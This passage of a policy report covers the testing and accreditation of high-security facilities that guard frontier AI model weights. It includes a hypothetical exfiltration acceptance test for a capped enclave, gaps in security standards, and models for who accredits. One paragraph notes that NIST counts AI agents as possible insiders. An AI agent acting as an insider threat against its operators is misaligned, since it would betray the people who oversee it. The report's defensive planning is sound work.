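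Government teams can also draw on classified intelligence about how rival states work, and they have experience with isolated classified networks. Their exercises can last longer, too. Mitch and colleagues describe an eight-month CISA assessment of a federal agency, whereas commercial tests usually take two or three months. Even an eight-month test involves far less work than an OC5 operation. A team of 20 would put in about 13 person-years in that time, while 1,000 people working on an OC5 operation for three years would put in 3,000.

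An agency may also hold back the best unpublished flaws it knows of, since using one in an exercise could reveal it to the defenders. So a failed break-in attempt doesn't show that the agency couldn't have broken in. A successful attempt is much more informative, because it shows the owner a weakness that a rival state might also find.

Government testers are scarce. Their teams have long struggled to hire and keep staff, and CISA's teams lost people in early 2025. If five facilities each had four eight-month exercises a year, the government would need about 13 full-time teams. Short exercises every quarter and a long one every year or two would be more practical.

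Some developers may not want government hackers on their networks. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with "purple teaming", in which the testers and the company's defenders work together openly. This helps build trust and fix flaws, but it provides weaker evidence for accepting the facility, because defenders who know an attack is coming will be unusually alert.

### An acceptance test for a capped enclave

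An assessor could test the cap on a Weight Enclave as follows. The facility and its settings are hypothetical.

The owner claims that someone who controls every computer in the enclave would need five years to send out its 2 terabytes of weights, even after compressing them 16-fold. For this to be true, no more than 6,300 bits per second can leave the enclave in total. The owner sets the limiter to 5,700 bits per second, with a burst allowance of 100,000 bits, and reserves the remaining 600 bits per second for leaks by all other routes combined.

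**The test.** It takes place before the real weights arrive:

1. The assessor loads 2 terabytes of random numbers in place of the weights. They are worthless to a thief, and nobody can compress them, so the amount recovered outside is the amount that leaked.
2. Testers receive administrator rights on every machine in the enclave and spend seven days trying to send out as much as they can. The assessor's own meter, with its own clock, counts the bits on the far side of the limiter.
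3. During the week, the testers restart the limiter 1,000 times, double the frequency of the enclave's clock, vary the limiter's power supply, and send messages of every length, including some longer than the burst allowance.
4. They also try to hide data in the pauses between messages.
5. They then unplug the outgoing line and spend another week trying everything else, such as radio, the power lines and the management network. Before they start, the assessor sends a known signal at 600 bits per second over each route to check that the receivers outside would detect it.

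The pass condition is that, in every interval of t seconds, the meter counts no more than 100,000 + 5,700t bits, plus a small margin for clock error.

| Interval | Most bits allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 105,700 |
| 1 hour | 20.6 million |
| 7 days | 3.45 billion |

The assessor has to check short intervals as well as the weekly total. An illegal burst of a million bits would add only 0.03 percent to the total, but someone who could repeat it every second would defeat the cap. The total should also be at least 99 percent of the allowed amount. A lower figure could mean that the testers never pushed the limiter to its maximum, or that the limiter blocks legitimate answers. Finally, the facility passes only if the testers recover no more than 600 bits per second through the pauses and all the other routes combined.

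The test can't confirm the assumption about compression, and it doesn't cover an employee who carries out a drive or the leak of small secrets such as a cryptographic key. A limiter with a hidden function triggered by a secret 128-bit message would almost certainly pass. The owner therefore also needs a proof of the limiter's design and an inspection of the device.

The assessor should repeat the relevant parts of the test after any change to the limiter, its power supply, the cabling or the shielding, after a meter reading above the cap, and after an unexplained gap in the logs. When a new side channel is published, the assessor should test that route too. Other changes only require a new calculation. For example, if the next model takes up 1 terabyte, the same cap protects it for two and a half years instead of five, and the owner has to lower the cap or accept the shorter period.

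Retests are harder once the real weights are inside, because testers shouldn't control machines that hold them. The owner can remove the weights first or connect spare machines to the same line. An SIDC could schedule this every year, but a laboratory would lose research time. The laboratory therefore has a reason to install a spare limiter and line that the assessor can test separately, though this leaves the rest of the enclave untested.

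### Standards to test against

Accreditation needs a common standard so that a pass at one facility means roughly the same as a pass at another. In its February 2026 gap analysis, FAI looked for such a standard among the most widely used security standards. These included NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53, SP 800-171 and AI Risk Management Framework, as well as the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the auditing scheme SOC 2 and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls.

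FAI examined what these documents assume about a system's architecture, where it can enforce rules, and what its operators can see. It then asked where those assumptions fail in a datacenter that trains frontier models and has a single owner and user.

| Area | Gap that FAI found |
|---|---|
| Internal traffic | Standards focus on data entering and leaving, but accelerators exchange huge volumes among themselves, where there are few places to inspect it |
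| Management network | One compromised controller can put a whole cluster at risk |
| Hardware and firmware | Operators must trust many more components, and with so few vendors they have little bargaining power |
| Checkpoints | Standards don't adequately protect the copies of a model saved during training |
| Detection and response | Normal monitoring may not keep up with the traffic, and stopping a run to investigate wastes computing time |
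| Physical security | Standards rarely require enough protection against escaping signals, except at classified sites |

An ordinary audit can miss the most valuable data, such as checkpoints. Developers save checkpoints so that a long training run can continue after a failure, but each one is also a portable copy of the model. A run that saves one every hour for 90 days produces 2,160 copies. An auditor who checks only the finished model would overlook the earlier copies, the last few of which may be almost as good.

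FAI thinks the existing standards work well in the environments they were written for. It recommends starting with the SP 800-53 controls for high-impact systems and adding an overlay, a document that adapts them to AI clusters. FAI compared documents, so its analysis can show what an audit would miss but not how often real datacenters fail in those areas. The analysis also covers only training sites, so it is more useful for a Weight Enclave than for an SIDC.

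In its July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, NIST adapts its earlier work on scientific supercomputers and divides an AI datacenter's computer systems into four zones. The computing zone contains the accelerators, and the data storage zone holds training data and models. Users and outside data enter through the access zone, while administrators run the system from the management zone. An assessor could use these zones to check that the owner's inventory is complete, though an SL5 facility would have a much smaller access zone than the commercial services NIST has in mind.

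Several of the threats NIST lists would make an assessor's work harder. Accelerators sometimes calculate wrong results without reporting an error, so sabotage can look like an ordinary fault. Malicious firmware can survive a full reinstall of the operating system. Data from one job may remain in an accelerator's memory for the next user to read. NIST also counts AI agents as possible insiders, which suggests that exercises with insider credentials should include an agent's account as well as an employee's.

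NIST recommends stronger protection of the access zone, extensive monitoring, and software that keeps jobs running when hardware fails. It also recommends that the system continuously check every user, device and program, and rely on hardware roots of trust and confidential computing. People should approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service. Operators should plan testing and compliance checks from the beginning, because an audit of the system on a single day soon goes out of date.

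An assessor can't certify a facility against the draft because it isn't a standard. Its comment period ran until September 25, 2026. NIST guidelines also don't apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve. An SIDC for intelligence agencies would probably be a national security system.

The SL5 draft is closer to a standard that an assessor could use. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on SP 800-53, as FAI had recommended a month earlier. It reproduces each NIST control, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance for SL5. One control, for example, requires organizations to prevent exfiltration and to test for it at a frequency they choose. The draft adds the hardware cap but doesn't set the cap's limit or the testing frequency, so a company could comply whether it tested every week or every five years.

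So far, the overlay includes controls from ten of SP 800-53's 20 families. The missing families include those on assessment and authorization, audit logs, incident response, maintenance and storage media. Thiergart and colleagues plan to base the complete version on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that handle information up to Secret. RAND's benchmark for SL5 calls for protection equivalent to Top Secret compartmented intelligence, so the final standard will have to add a good deal to that baseline.

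### Who should accredit the facility

A government official normally accredits a SCIF, but under the SL5 draft, the company's chief security officer or the manager responsible for the site's security accredits the facility. They know the facility well and can act immediately when something changes. But they work for a company that has spent billions on the building and wants to open it, and they may have to judge their own design. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

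Self-assessment has worked poorly in other fields. The US health department at first relied mainly on healthcare organizations to assess their own compliance with the privacy law HIPAA, but when it audited a sample, many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department let contractors certify their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found missing multi-factor authentication and poorly protected data. It now requires outside assessments for many contractors. Mitch and colleagues conclude that self-assessment alone isn't enough. A developer that chooses to build an SL5 facility is probably more motivated than the average clinic, but its security measures also cost far more and interfere with its research.

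A government body would be more independent, and it could draw on intelligence and have its own attackers test the facility. But it may lack expertise in AI, and companies may do only the minimum needed to pass its inspections. If the government also owns the facility or uses its models, a separate agency should do the accrediting. An industry consortium would understand the technology better, but its members might set weak standards to keep everyone's support, and they would be reluctant to show competitors how they protect their models.

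Mitch and colleagues studied seven compliance programs in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and healthcare, and outlined four models for AI:

| Model | Law it needs | Staff it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | A new act of Congress | A regulator in the Commerce Department with a five-member board, security and compliance experts and inspectors, and testers from the NSA or CISA |
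| Authorization for federal use | A White House policy memo and a new procurement rule | An office within FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services, and accredited private assessors |
| Industry certification | None to begin with, though similar programs rely on government-backed enforcement | A consortium with committees for standards, certification, disputes and auditors' qualifications, plus outside auditors |
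| Self-regulation with government help | No general mandate, but clearer legal protection for sharing threat information, and new authority for some background checks | A lead agency for contact with developers, government testers and background investigators |

They rate the mandatory model highest for security, because it would cover every developer of high-risk AI models and give inspectors real powers. But its toughest standards would generally correspond to SL3 and SL4. Only the model for federal use requires SL5, for AI models that handle Secret and Top Secret data. That model would suit an SIDC that serves intelligence agencies, but it wouldn't apply to a developer that doesn't seek such work and uses its best AI model only for its own research.

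Fines alone probably wouldn't persuade a company to build to SL5 either. In the mandatory model, penalties for critical violations start at $10 million and grow daily, but the outline suggests capping them at about 2 percent of annual revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue would pay at most $1 billion, while security might add $13 billion to the cost of a 1 GW site. The regulator's power to stop the company from training or deploying a model would be a much stronger incentive.

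Three of the models include outside audits, and two of these would also publicly name companies that fail to comply. Publishing details would be risky for an SL5 facility, because a description of an unrepaired weakness would help an attacker. The accreditor could announce that it has suspended approval but keep the reason secret until the owner has fixed the problem. The mandatory model also protects employees who report violations confidentially, which would be useful if managers gradually relaxed the rules between inspections.

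An SIDC that handles classified work could have a government accreditor from the start, but a private laboratory with no government work might have to wait years for a regulator. Until then, its security officer could certify that the site is ready, and a contract could give outside assessors the final decision on whether to load the weights. The contract should also let the assessors report problems to the government without the company's permission.
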